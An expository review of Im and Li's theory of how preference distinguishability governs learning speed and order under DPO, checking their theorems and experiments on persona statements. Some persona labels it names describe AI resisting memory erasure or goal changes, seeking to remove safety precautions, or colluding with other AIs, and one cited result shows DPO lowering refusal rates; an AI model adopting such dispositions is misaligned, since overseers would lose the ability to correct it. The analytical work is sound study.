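# Im and Li's theory of learning dynamics in preference alignment

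## The training method and the simplified setting Im and Li analyse

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model toward the answers that people prefer. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), Shawn Im and Yixuan (Sharon) Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked which property of the preference data governs how fast a model learns at this stage, and what it learns first. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers before it answers. Im and Li found that training changes the model faster when the lists for prompts that call for one answer are farther from the lists for prompts that call for the other. When several behaviours share one training run, the model tends to learn the well-separated ones first. Im and Li posted the paper on 27 March 2024 and published it that July at the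 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna.

### From preference pairs to a single loss

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). To turn such pairs into something a model can fit, researchers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

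P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a large difference gives near certainty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this model in two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to estimate r from the collected pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize the reward of the answers it generates, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this training, and a coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

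Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact optimum, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the language model π_θ alone:

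Loss = −average of log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_θ(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ] ).

The quantity inside σ is the reward margin, which is β times the change from the reference model in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Training increases this margin. The margin can grow even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

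Im and Li chose DPO because the full RLHF pipeline is hard to analyse. A theory of RLHF would have to describe both the learned reward model and how it then steers the language model, whereas DPO involves only the language model and the dataset. They justify the substitution with Rafailov and colleagues' result that, under mild assumptions, both methods have the same optimal policy. That result doesn't show that the methods have the same learning dynamics, because they could still learn things in a different order. Im and Li expect distinguishability to matter in much the same way under reinforcement learning, but they list this among their limitations as a question for further study.

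### The persona task

Im and Li used the persona statements that Perez and colleagues published at Anthropic in 2022 as their data. Each behaviour, or persona, is a trait or view, such as agreeableness, "subscribes to Buddhism" or "desire to not have memory erased". Each has 500 statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. For agreeableness, one positive statement is "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect", and a negative one is "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations and arguments with others".

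Im and Li put every statement into the same prompt, "Is the following statement something you would say?", and trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters, to answer in one word. The preferred answer is Yes and the rejected answer is No for positive statements, and the reverse for negative ones. The statement's class determines the label, without human raters comparing answers, so the task is two-way classification in the format of preference data.

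Llama-2-7B maps the prompt x to a final hidden state, the embedding g(x), which is a vector of d = 4,096 numbers. The unembedding layer is a matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with g(x). A softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Preference distinguishability is the distance between the average embedding of the positive statements, μ₊, and that of the negative statements, μ₋. Im and Li write it as ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ = d^Δ. With d = 4,096, the distance is 1 when Δ = 0 and 64 when Δ = ½. In a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, the positive and negative statements are well separated for agreeableness and much less so for "subscribes to total utilitarianism".

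This quantity is the distance between two groups of prompts, those that should get a Yes and those that should get a No. The paper's introduction misleadingly describes it as "how far apart the distributions for the preferred and non-preferred responses are", but the responses are Yes and No for every statement and every behaviour. A dataset in which raters choose between two long answers to one prompt has no such groups of prompts, so it is not obvious what the measure would be there.

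### The reduction to logistic regression

Im and Li's theory covers the case where only W_U changes and the rest of the network stays fixed. Write W_U[y] for the row of token y. The probability of answering y is exp(W_U[y]·g(x)) divided by a normalizer, the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. Yes and No are single tokens and follow the same prompt, so they share a normalizer, and it cancels from their ratio:

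log( P(Yes | x) / P(No | x) ) = (W_U[Yes] − W_U[No])·g(x).

The difference between the two rows is the decision boundary. When its product with an embedding is positive, the model favours Yes over No.

The DPO loss now contains no rows of W_U except these two, so gradient descent leaves all the others where they were. For an example with margin m, the gradient with respect to the preferred answer's row is −βσ(−m)g(x), and with respect to the rejected answer's row it is +βσ(−m)g(x). Each step therefore moves the two rows by equal and opposite amounts. If the Yes row has moved by w since the start, the No row has moved by −w, and the log-odds of Yes over No have changed by 2w·g(x). The margin is

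m = 2βw·g(x) for a positive statement, and m = −2βw·g(x) for a negative one.

Each example contributes a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)), so training is logistic regression, the textbook method for separating two classes with a linear rule. The embeddings are fixed inputs, there is no intercept, and only w is learned. For a model with seven billion parameters, this simplification reduces training to a convex problem in 4,096 variables.

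At the start w is zero, so every example has margin 0 and loss log 2, about 0.693. This is true whether or not the model already answers the example correctly, because DPO measures only change from the reference model. The original rows of W_U do not enter the loss, so the path of w depends only on the embeddings, the labels, β and the learning rate η. The original rows still affect the model's answers, since the boundary after training is the original one plus 2w.

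The first step follows directly. With all margins at 0, every example carries the same weight, σ(0) = ½. Half the examples are positive and half negative, so gradient descent moves the Yes row by

w = ηβ · ½ · (½μ̂₊ − ½μ̂₋) = (ηβ/4)(μ̂₊ − μ̂₋),

where the hats mark averages over the training sample. The step points from the mean of the negative statements toward the mean of the positive ones, and its length is proportional to the distance between them. This is the root of the theorems on learning speed. On later steps the weights σ(−m) drift apart: examples with a positive margin count for less than ½ and examples with a negative margin for more, so w gradually stops being a plain difference of means.

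Im and Li introduce Equations 9 to 11 in the paper's appendix as the gradient of the loss, but the equations give the negative gradient, which is the direction of descent. The updates Im and Li derive from them are correct.

### What the setting leaves out

Ordinary preference training meets none of the conditions that simplified the algebra. Real answers have many tokens, and the model computes a new embedding after each one. Once a preferred and a rejected answer diverge, their embeddings have different normalizers, which no longer cancel. Developers also usually train more than the last layer, so the embeddings, which are the inputs to the regression, change during training.

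Im and Li's theorems assume plain gradient descent, but their experiments on the full model use AdamW, an adaptive optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. On the first step, this division almost entirely removes the effect of the gradient's size, so each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate in whichever direction lowers the loss. The length of that step therefore barely depends on the distance between the two groups of statements.

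The frozen embeddings also exclude a well-known effect of DPO, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable as training goes on. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute it to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already improbable answer also lowers most other answers and shifts the probability to whichever answer was most likely beforehand. In one of their DPO experiments, the average log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, while almost every other response they tracked became less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall likelihood displacement and found it on these same persona statements. They trained whole models by DPO on a single prompt, with Yes preferred to No, and the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 in Llama-3-8B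 and from 0.96 to 0.27 in OLMo-1B, averaged over ten runs. This was fairly harmless, since the tokens that gained were variants such as "yes". The result was worse when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, because the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of Yes rose. In a safety experiment, DPO training meant only to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

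In Im and Li's setting no example can gain margin while its preferred answer loses probability. Take a positive statement, let c = w·g(x), and suppose that Yes, No and all other tokens together start with probabilities p, q and r. Training adds c to the score of Yes, subtracts c from the score of No and leaves the other scores alone, so the new probability of Yes is

p / (p + q·e^(−2c) + r·e^(−c)).

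If c is positive, the denominator is smaller than p + q + r = 1, and Yes has become more probable. If c is negative, Yes has become less probable, but the margin 2βc is also negative. The same argument holds for negative statements with Yes and No exchanged, and it applies to each step as well as to the whole run. Razin and colleagues prove the version with one training example and use it to argue against the squeezing explanation, because with a fixed embedding the upward push on the preferred answer always makes up for the squeeze from the downward push on the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pressures act together. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon and traces it to the negative gradient on rejected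 answers.

The first step can still make the correct answer less likely on individual statements. Half the prompts call for No, and each of them lowers the probability of Yes on any prompt whose embedding has a positive inner product with its own. Razin and colleagues checked one persona behaviour in three models and found that all such products were positive. A positive statement therefore benefits from the first step only if its embedding has a larger inner product with μ̂₊ than with μ̂₋. In a toy case where all positive statements sit at (1, 0) and all negative ones at (3, 0), the step points left and Yes loses probability on both groups. But the margin on the positive statements also falls, so this is an ordinary failure to fit the data and would show up in the loss.

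Displacement can occur only if the embedding g(x) can change during training. Gradient descent then also shifts g(x) in the direction W_U[Yes] − W_U[No], which changes the score of every token in the vocabulary according to how well that token's row aligns with this direction. The row for lower-case "yes" may align better than the row for "Yes", in which case probability shifts to "yes". For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict displacement with a score called CHES, which compares the embeddings along the preferred answer with those along the rejected one. The more similar they are, the more the preferred answer's probability tends to fall. CHES compares two answers to one prompt, whereas Im and Li compare two groups of prompts. On the persona task, CHES is zero for every statement because both one-token answers start from the same embedding.

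## How the distance between the two kinds of statement sets the speed of learning

The first step of last-layer training moves the Yes row by (ηβ/4)(μ̂₊ − μ̂₋), in proportion to the distance between the two groups. In Theorem 4.1, Im and Li extend this from one step to many. After t steps of gradient descent, with high probability,

‖W_U(t) − W_U(0)‖ ≤ 6β′ηt·d^(Δ−1/2).

The left side measures how far the unembedding layer has moved. On the right, β′ stands for β√d, because Im and Li shrink β as the dimension d grows to keep the margins moderate even though the embeddings get longer. Substituting β√d for β′ cancels the dimension, and the bound becomes 6βηt‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. It is proportional to the number of steps t and to the distance between the two groups.

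### A ceiling on the movement of the weights

The theorem assumes that the embeddings in each group are drawn independently at random from distributions that may have heavier tails than the normal. The length of a typical embedding must be at most c_n√d, and the variance in any single direction must be at most c_v√d, where c_n and c_v are constants. The distance between the groups must be at most √d, which is 64 for Llama-2-7B. The learning rate must be small enough that β′²ηc_n² ≤ ¼. Im and Li report that the conditions on the means and variances hold for Llama-2-7B with small constants.

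The proof starts from the two sample means. If each lies within d^Δ of its true mean, they are at most 3d^Δ apart, and the first step has length at most (3/4)ηβd^Δ. Im and Li then bound the length of every embedding by 2c_n√d, using a result from *Some notes on concentration for α-subexponential random variables* (2020). Because the first step is short and the embeddings are bounded, the reward margin m is small, so each example's weight σ(−m) stays close to its initial value of ½. The length of the second step is therefore at most 1 + 2β′²ηc_n² times the bound on the first, and this factor is at most 1.5.

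For later steps Im and Li use induction, but the printed argument fails. They bound the length of step t by (3/4)β′ηd^(Δ−1/2) times the sum, for i from 1 to t, of (t + 1 − i)(2β′²ηc_n²)^(i−1). The first term of that sum is t, so the bound on a single step grows with t, but the theorem requires a constant bound.

The convexity of the loss fixes this. The gradient of a convex loss never gets longer from one step to the next if the learning rate times the largest curvature is at most 2. The curvature here is at most β²‖g(x)‖²/2 for the longest embedding, which is at most 2β′²c_n². Multiplying by η gives at most ½. No step is therefore longer than the first, and the Yes row moves by at most (3/4)ηβt‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ in t steps. The No row moves equally far in the opposite direction, so the norm of the whole change is √2 times that of the Yes row's change. The constant in the theorem could then be about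 1.06 instead of 6.

A second gap is in the bound on the sample means' errors. The proof bounds the length of the error μ̂₊ − μ₊ by bounding its projection on one fixed direction. But the direction of the error differs from sample to sample, and small errors in thousands of directions add up. With n/2 statements in a group, the typical length of the error is √(2·Tr Σ/n), where Tr Σ is the total variance over all directions. For normal data, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) gives a bound with two terms, one from the total variance and one from the largest variance in any direction. Im and Li's proof has only the second kind of term. Under their assumptions, the missing term can be as large as c_n√(2d/n). It shrinks as the number of statements grows, but when the groups are close together and the dataset is small, it can exceed the distance between the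 groups.

Even with both gaps closed, Theorem 4.1 gives only an upper bound on how fast the weights change. It implies that they cannot change quickly when a behaviour is poorly separated, but not that they will when it is well separated. Im and Li go further in their introduction, where they describe higher distinguishability as leading to faster change.

The proof of Im and Li's next theorem supplies the missing lower bound. The Yes row moves by at least (β′ηt/16)·d^(Δ−1/2), under a stricter limit on the variance and for a limited number of steps. For the whole layer, the lower bound is about 0.09βηt‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ and the upper bound is 6βηt‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, so the bounds alone could show which of two behaviours is learned faster only if one had about 68 times the separation of the other. The exact formula for the first step is more informative, and later steps resemble the first while the margins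 are small.

### From the weights to the loss

What matters in practice is how fast the loss falls, and here distance counts twice. After the first step, the average reward margin over the training set is

βw·(μ̂₊ − μ̂₋) = (ηβ²/4)‖μ̂₊ − μ̂₋‖².

One factor of the distance comes from the length of the step. The other comes from the embeddings, because the same step changes the log-odds more when the two groups lie farther apart along it. At a margin of zero the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) has slope −½, so the first drop in loss is about

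ηβ²‖μ̂₊ − μ̂₋‖²/8.

Doubling the distance therefore doubles the movement of the weights and quadruples the initial fall in the loss.

### The experiments on single behaviours

Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-2-7B separately on each of five behaviours. From least to most distinguishable, these were "subscribes to average utilitarianism", a willingness to build an AI with other goals in order to finish a task, "optionality increasing", the wish not to have one's memory erased, and "subscribes to Buddhism".

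In the first experiment, Im and Li trained only the unembedding layer, which is close to the setting of the theorem. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from part of the data. Over about 12 epochs, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviours. The weights also moved faster, along nearly straight lines, as expected from the theory. In Im and Li's plot, the losses fall from about 0.69 to roughly 0.60. A loss of 0.60 corresponds to a margin of about 0.2, at which an example's weight in the gradient is 0.45, compared with 0.50 initially, so the gradient had barely weakened by the end.

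In a second, harder test, Im and Li trained all the parameters with AdamW for one epoch, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.01. Loss again fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviours, on both training and held-out statements. This time the training losses fell to as low as about 0.35, well outside the range where all examples count about equally.

Theorem 4.1 does not explain this second result, for two reasons. First, AdamW's initial step has nearly the same length for every behaviour. In the unembedding layer, such a step lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the distance rather than to its square, as long as the difference between the means is spread over the coordinates in a similar way for each behaviour. Second, the starting gradient in the other layers depends on a different quantity. For any parameter, the gradient is β/4 times the gap between the parameter's average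 effect on the log-odds of Yes over No for negative statements and its average effect for positive ones. For the Yes row, this gap is the distance between mean embeddings. In other layers it need not be, and Im and Li do not measure it. They show only by experiment that the order of the behaviours survives full training.

The order also held when Im and Li repeated the full training with β at 0.001, 0.1 and 1. At β = 1 they had to lower the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ because the loss oscillated widely. The order held again for Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, at β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

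Im and Li present all of these results as curves, not tables, and they rank the behaviours without giving the distances. Readers can see that the order is right, but they cannot check whether the loss falls with the square of the distance, or how much of the difference between behaviours is due to distance. Behaviours also differ in other ways, such as the spread of their embeddings, and five behaviours are too few to separate these influences.

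### Does the decision boundary turn the right way?

Moving the weights quickly is of little use if they move in the wrong direction. Theorem 4.2 concerns the angle between the decision boundary and the difference of means μ₊ − μ₋, which Im and Li call the near-optimal boundary. (It is the best linear direction when both groups vary equally in all directions, and may be far from the best when they do not.)

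Let W_B be the original decision boundary and φ its cosine with μ₊ − μ₋, so that φ = 1 means perfect alignment and φ = 0 a right angle. After t steps, the theorem guarantees a cosine of at least

φ + (1 − 13d^(−v) − φ)·β′ηt·d^(Δ−1/2) / (8‖W_B‖ + 1/(24β′c_n′)).

The number v sets the limit on the variance, which may not exceed c_v·d^(1/2−2v) in any direction, and d^(−v) may be at most 1/16. The constant c_n′ limits the length of a typical embedding relative to the distance between the groups. The guarantee covers at most d^(1/2−Δ−v)/(72β′²ηc_n′) steps. During these steps, the margins stay so small that every step points nearly along the difference of means, and together the steps turn the original boundary toward that direction.

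The theorem guarantees very little turning. Write u for d^(−v) and insert the largest permitted t. The gain in cosine becomes

u(1 − φ − 13u) / (576β′c_n′‖W_B‖ + 3),

which is at most u(1 − φ − 13u)/3. This expression is largest at u = (1 − φ)/26, where it equals (1 − φ)²/156. For a boundary that starts at a right angle to the difference of means, the guaranteed gain is therefore under 0.0065, a turn of less than 0.4 degrees. For one that starts closer, it is smaller still. The real boundary may turn much further, but the proof stops following it once the margins begin to grow.

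The permitted range is also narrow. Im and Li require v to be at most ½ − Δ, and together with d^(−v) ≤ 1/16 this limits the distance between the groups to √d/16, which is 4 when d = 4,096. The theorem therefore excludes the most distinguishable behaviours, which a model should learn fastest.

Theorem 4.3 turns the angle into a statement about accuracy. Suppose that φ is not negative, that d^(−v) is below (1 − φ)/13, and that at least p% of the statements lie on the correct side of the boundary given by μ₊ − μ₋ with enough room to spare. Then, after the full number of permitted steps, the model answers at least p% of them correctly. The room to spare is the length of the embedding's projection onto the difference of means, which Im and Li call m. (It is unrelated to the reward margin.)

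But no statement can have enough room. Let S be the guaranteed cosine after training. The proof first finds, in Equation 36, that a statement is safe if

m ≥ √(1 − S²)·‖g(x)‖ / S.

The proof then replaces √(1 − S²) by 1 and ‖g(x)‖ by its cap, which gives m ≥ 2c_n√d/S. The theorem's condition is at least as strict, so it requires a projection longer than 2c_n√d, since S is below 1. But the proof has already capped the vector's length at 2c_n√d, and a projection is never longer than its vector. So p is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%.

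Keeping Equation 36 as the condition avoids the contradiction, but the result is still weak. Because m cannot exceed ‖g(x)‖, a statement can qualify only if S is at least 1/√2, about 0.71. Training adds less than 0.0065 to S, so the boundary would have to lie within about 45 degrees of the difference of means before training began. Im and Li interpret the result to mean that a distinguishable behaviour reaches high accuracy within a number of steps inversely proportional to its distinguishability. This may be true, but the support for it comes from their experiments, not from this theorem.

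### Measured distances and noisy labels

Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, examines how many wrong labels preference training can tolerate. It includes the measured distances that their earlier paper lacks. The table gives the distance between the mean embeddings of positive and negative statements for two persona behaviours in three of Meta's Llama models.

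| Model | "Desire to remove safety precautions" | "Willingness to make acausal trades" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.33 | 10.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.09 | 18.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.21 | 19.46 |

The average embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has length 139.6, so even the better separated groups are only about 13% of an embedding's length apart. By the formulas above, the first step of last-layer training on "willingness to make acausal trades" would move the weights 3.6 times as far as the first step on "desire to remove safety precautions" and would lower the loss about 13 times as much.

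By these measurements, the missing sampling error is small enough for Theorem 4.1 but too large for Theorem 4.2. Averaged over all the personas, the cosine between an embedding and its group's mean is 0.9557, so the mean has length 133.4 and the total variance is about 139.6² − 133.4², or roughly 1,690. With 500 statements, a sample mean is typically off by √(1,690/500), about 1.8. Theorem 4.1 needs an error no larger than the distance between the groups, and 1.8 is well within the first behaviour's distance of 5.09. Theorem 4.2 needs an error of at most a sixteenth of the distance, which is 0.32 for the first behaviour and 1.14 for the second. That would take about 16,700 statements in each group for the first behaviour and 1,300 for the second, if their variance is typical. Equation 36 does no better on these figures. In at least one of the two groups, the average projection is at most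 half the distance, or 9.1 for the second behaviour, and a statement at that average would be safe only if the boundary were within 4 degrees of the difference of means.

Im and Li use a different model of the data for the new theory. They place the embeddings on a sphere because Llama normalizes its final hidden states, whose lengths vary by less than 1%. Each group follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Its density is proportional to e^(κμ·x), where μ is the group's mean direction and κ controls how tightly the embeddings cluster around μ. Im and Li rescale κ to γ = 2κ/d. Their theory covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively.

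Label noise either flips each label with probability ε or makes labels more random where the true preference is weaker. Error is the share of new examples on which the reward margin is not positive. Unlike accuracy in Theorem 4.3, this measure does not depend on the original boundary W_B, so a model can have a positive margin on a statement and still answer it wrongly.

For N training examples and a limited training time, the main theorem bounds this error by

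c·exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

as long as ε stays below ½ by a gap of order ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N/N). The tighter the groups and the larger the dataset, the closer the noise can come to pure chance. At ε = ½ the expected error is exactly one half. The proof of this is neat: reversing every label reverses every update, so the model trained on the reversed labels is wrong exactly where the other is right.

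The full statement of the bound, in the appendix, has a condition that real embeddings do not meet. The cosine of half the angle between the two mean directions must be less than γ/(5(γ + 2)), and therefore less than 1/5, so the directions must be more than 156 degrees apart. The distances measured in Llama-3.1-8B correspond to angles of about 2 and 8 degrees. The bound also requires the tangent of the half-angle to be at most √(log N). Together, the two conditions require log N to be above 24, which means N must be above 26 billion. The quantities in the formula plausibly matter, but, as with the earlier theorems, the formula gives no usable guarantee for the persona data.

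The experiments are more persuasive. Im and Li first trained a linear model on artificial data with 512 dimensions, 100 times for each setting, and found that the model stayed accurate at higher noise rates when the groups were tighter or the samples larger. They then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on the two behaviours in the table, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels, and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs. The model stayed accurate up to a higher noise rate on "willingness to make acausal trades" than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as noise increased. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

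The first-step formula suggests that this is because a well-separated behaviour has more signal to lose. Flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the expected difference between the groups labelled Yes and No by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.4, a distance of 18.26 shrinks to 3.65 and one of 5.09 shrinks to 1.02, while the random error in the sample means does not shrink.

Of the three models, the instruction-tuned one had the largest distances and was the most robust to flipped labels on both behaviours, and the 3B model was the least robust. Beyond a certain distance, further increases improved robustness only slightly. Im and Li recommend measuring the separation before training and choosing a noise-resistant loss where it is poor. They add that separation depends on the model as much as on the dataset, so a preference that is clear to people can still be poorly separated in a given model's embeddings.

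## Which behaviours are learned first when several are trained together

Preference datasets usually mix many traits and topics, so a model learns several behaviours in one training run. Im and Li derive a score called the priority level, which measures how much the first joint training step helps each behaviour.

### The priority level

Take m behaviours with equally many statements. For behaviour i, let b_i be the average embedding of the positive statements in the training sample minus that of the negative ones. As with a single behaviour, the first step of last-layer training moves the Yes row along the difference of means, here averaged over the behaviours:

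w = (ηβ/4)·b̄, where b̄ = (b₁ + … + b_m)/m.

The average reward margin on behaviour i then rises by

βw·b_i = (ηβ²/4)·(b̄·b_i).

Im and Li call this the average improvement in the logits, although the log-odds of the correct answer actually rise by this amount divided by β. To put the gains on a common scale, they define

P_i = b̄·b_i / (‖b̄‖‖b_*‖),

where b_* is the longest of the b_i. The denominator is the same for every behaviour in the run, so the order depends only on b̄·b_i. A behaviour has high priority if its two groups of statements lie far apart and its direction agrees with the average direction of the mixture. P_i never exceeds 1, and it is negative when the joint step hurts the behaviour.

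The score ranks behaviours within one run but doesn't show how speeds differ across runs, because doubling every b_i would quadruple all the gains and leave every P_i unchanged.

The worked example uses the distances measured in Llama-3.1-8B for two behaviours, 5.09 for "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18.26 for "willingness to make acausal trades". The angle between their directions also matters, but Im and Li do not report it, so the cosines in the table are illustrative.

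| Cosine between b₁ and b₂ | Priority of the weaker behaviour | Priority of the stronger behaviour | Stronger behaviour's gain relative to the weaker one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 6.7 times |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 12.9 times |
| −0.3 | −0.01 | 0.96 | the weaker behaviour loses margin |

When the two vectors b_i are at right angles, b̄·b_i is half of ‖b_i‖², so the ratio of the gains is (18.26/5.09)², or 12.9. Training the behaviours separately would give the same ratio. The stronger behaviour does not reduce the weaker one's gain, which is half what it would be alone only because the weaker behaviour supplies half of the data.

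The behaviours affect each other only when their directions are not at right angles. If the cosine between the directions is 0.3, a step toward the stronger behaviour also helps the weaker one, which gains about twice as much as it would at right angles. If the cosine is below −0.28 (−5.09/18.26), the first step makes the weaker behaviour worse.

A developer might try to equalize the gains by giving more weight to the weaker behaviour. If b₁ and b₂ were at right angles, the weaker behaviour would need 12.9 times the weight of the stronger one, or about 93% of the total. If the cosine between them were above 0.28, no choice of weights would work. Even a step that used only the weaker behaviour's statements would raise the stronger behaviour's margin more, because b₁·b₂ would be larger than ‖b₁‖².

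### The experiments on pairs

Im and Li tested the idea by training Llama-2-7B on two behaviours at a time and plotting the training loss for each. The pair with the larger priority gap was "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that" and "risk seeking". The pair with the smaller gap was "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam". When they trained only the unembedding layer, the loss fell faster for the higher-priority behaviour, and the two curves separated more in the large-gap pair. Training all the parameters gave the same pattern, with similar curves for the two behaviours in the small-gap pair.

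Im and Li repeated the full training on Mistral-7B with two other pairs of behaviours. The large-gap pair was "willingness to be non HHH to not have current goals changed by training" (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless) and "desire to cooperate with different AIs to achieve its goals". The small-gap pair was the same cooperation behaviour and "has strong aesthetic preferences". Again, the pair with the larger gap in priority had the larger gap in loss, and the small-gap pair's loss curves stayed very close for most of training.

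The experiments cover four pairs and seven behaviours in all, and Im and Li describe the priority gaps only as larger or smaller. They also do not compare joint training with training each behaviour alone. A behaviour that is learned more slowly in a pair might be just as slow alone, as the formula predicts for directions at right angles. The curves therefore support the predicted order, but they do not show that training one behaviour slows the learning of another.

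### Delayed or lost?

Im and Li are mainly concerned that models trained with DPO may not learn behaviours in the order of their importance to people. They suggest that a model might learn certain political views or ideological beliefs before other behaviours, and that training may harm behaviours that are important but hard to distinguish. They propose shaping the training examples so that the order of learning matches human priorities.

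The derivation covers only the first step, so it does not show lasting harm. As training fits the well-separated examples, their weights σ(−m) shrink, and the behaviour learned more slowly contributes a growing share of the gradient.

A toy case shows how this plays out. Put all of behaviour i's positive statements at b_i/2 and all of its negative ones at −b_i/2, with two behaviours at right angles. For small steps, the margin m of behaviour i after t steps satisfies

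m + e^m − 1 = (ηβ²/4)·‖b_i‖²·t.

The time to reach a given margin is therefore inversely proportional to the squared distance. With distances of 5.09 and 18.26, the weaker behaviour takes 12.9 times as long as the stronger one to reach the same margin. When the stronger behaviour has a margin of 2, its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, while the weaker one's loss is still 0.55. The weaker behaviour catches up later, and by the time the stronger one has a margin of 5, the weaker one's loss is 0.09 and the stronger one's is 0.007.

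The weaker behaviour can still be learned when the two directions conflict. If the cosine between them is −0.3, it loses margin at first but starts to regain it once the stronger behaviour's margin reaches about 0.14. The weaker behaviour is lost for good only if the directions are exactly opposite, because then no single boundary in the last layer can work for both. Real groups of statements overlap, so a poorly separated behaviour may also end with a higher loss no matter how long training lasts.

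The order of learning therefore matters most when training is short. Im and Li trained the full models for a single epoch and describe one or two epochs as standard, so a behaviour that needs 12.9 times as many steps might still be far behind at the end. However, the exact ratio holds only for plain gradient descent on the last layer, not for full training with AdamW.

### More values and more data

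*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) examines how many examples a model needs as the number of values grows. A value here is the same kind of thing as a persona. Im and Li model K values, each with one cluster of embeddings for statements that express it and another for statements that oppose it. The clusters for value i are centred at s + c_i and s − c_i, where s is a component that all embeddings share. The vectors c_i have length 1 and are at right angles to one another and to s.

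The assumptions of this set-up rule out differences in priority. Every pair of clusters is exactly 2 apart, and if all the values share the same two answers, each has priority 1/√K. An extension in the appendix allows the directions to deviate slightly from right angles but keeps the lengths equal. The paper therefore can't show whether a poorly separated value is learned more slowly. It instead examines how much diversity impairs learning when all values are equally easy to learn.

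With Q training examples in each cluster, the main theorem bounds the share of new examples with a non-positive reward margin by

2KQ²·e^(−Q/45).

To bring the error bound below 5%, Q, the number of examples per cluster, must be about 764 for one value, 880 for ten and 995 for a hundred. Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds about 115 examples per cluster. Im and Li call this logarithmic growth a scaling law and conclude that the number of examples per value must grow in this way. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the error, so this many examples are enough, but fewer might be enough too.

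The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for the persona data. With 500 statements per cluster (Q = 500), its bound on the error rate is 7.5 even for a single value, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also requires the shared component s to be at most half as long as c_i. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average embedding of a group has a length of about 133, most of it shared between personas, while half the distance between the two groups is 2.5 or 9.1 for the behaviours in the worked example.

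The persona task also breaks the theorem's assumption that no two values use the same pair of answers, since every value uses Yes and No. This assumption keeps the interactions between examples of different values small. In last-layer training, two examples affect each other's margins in proportion to the inner product of their embeddings, multiplied by a factor for the answers they share. This factor is 2 if both examples have the same preferred answer and the same rejected one, −2 if the two answers are swapped, and 0 if the examples have no answer token in common.

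Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen personas, using 90% of the statements for training and 10% for testing. After a given number of steps, the average reward margin had grown less when there were more personas, whether they trained only the last layer or the full model. The first-step formula predicts this when the personas' directions are at right angles to each other, because each of the K personas then supplies only 1/K of the gradient.

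Im and Li also trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B-Base on up to eight personas. The table gives the share of test examples that each model got wrong after full training.

| Number of personas | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 18.3% |

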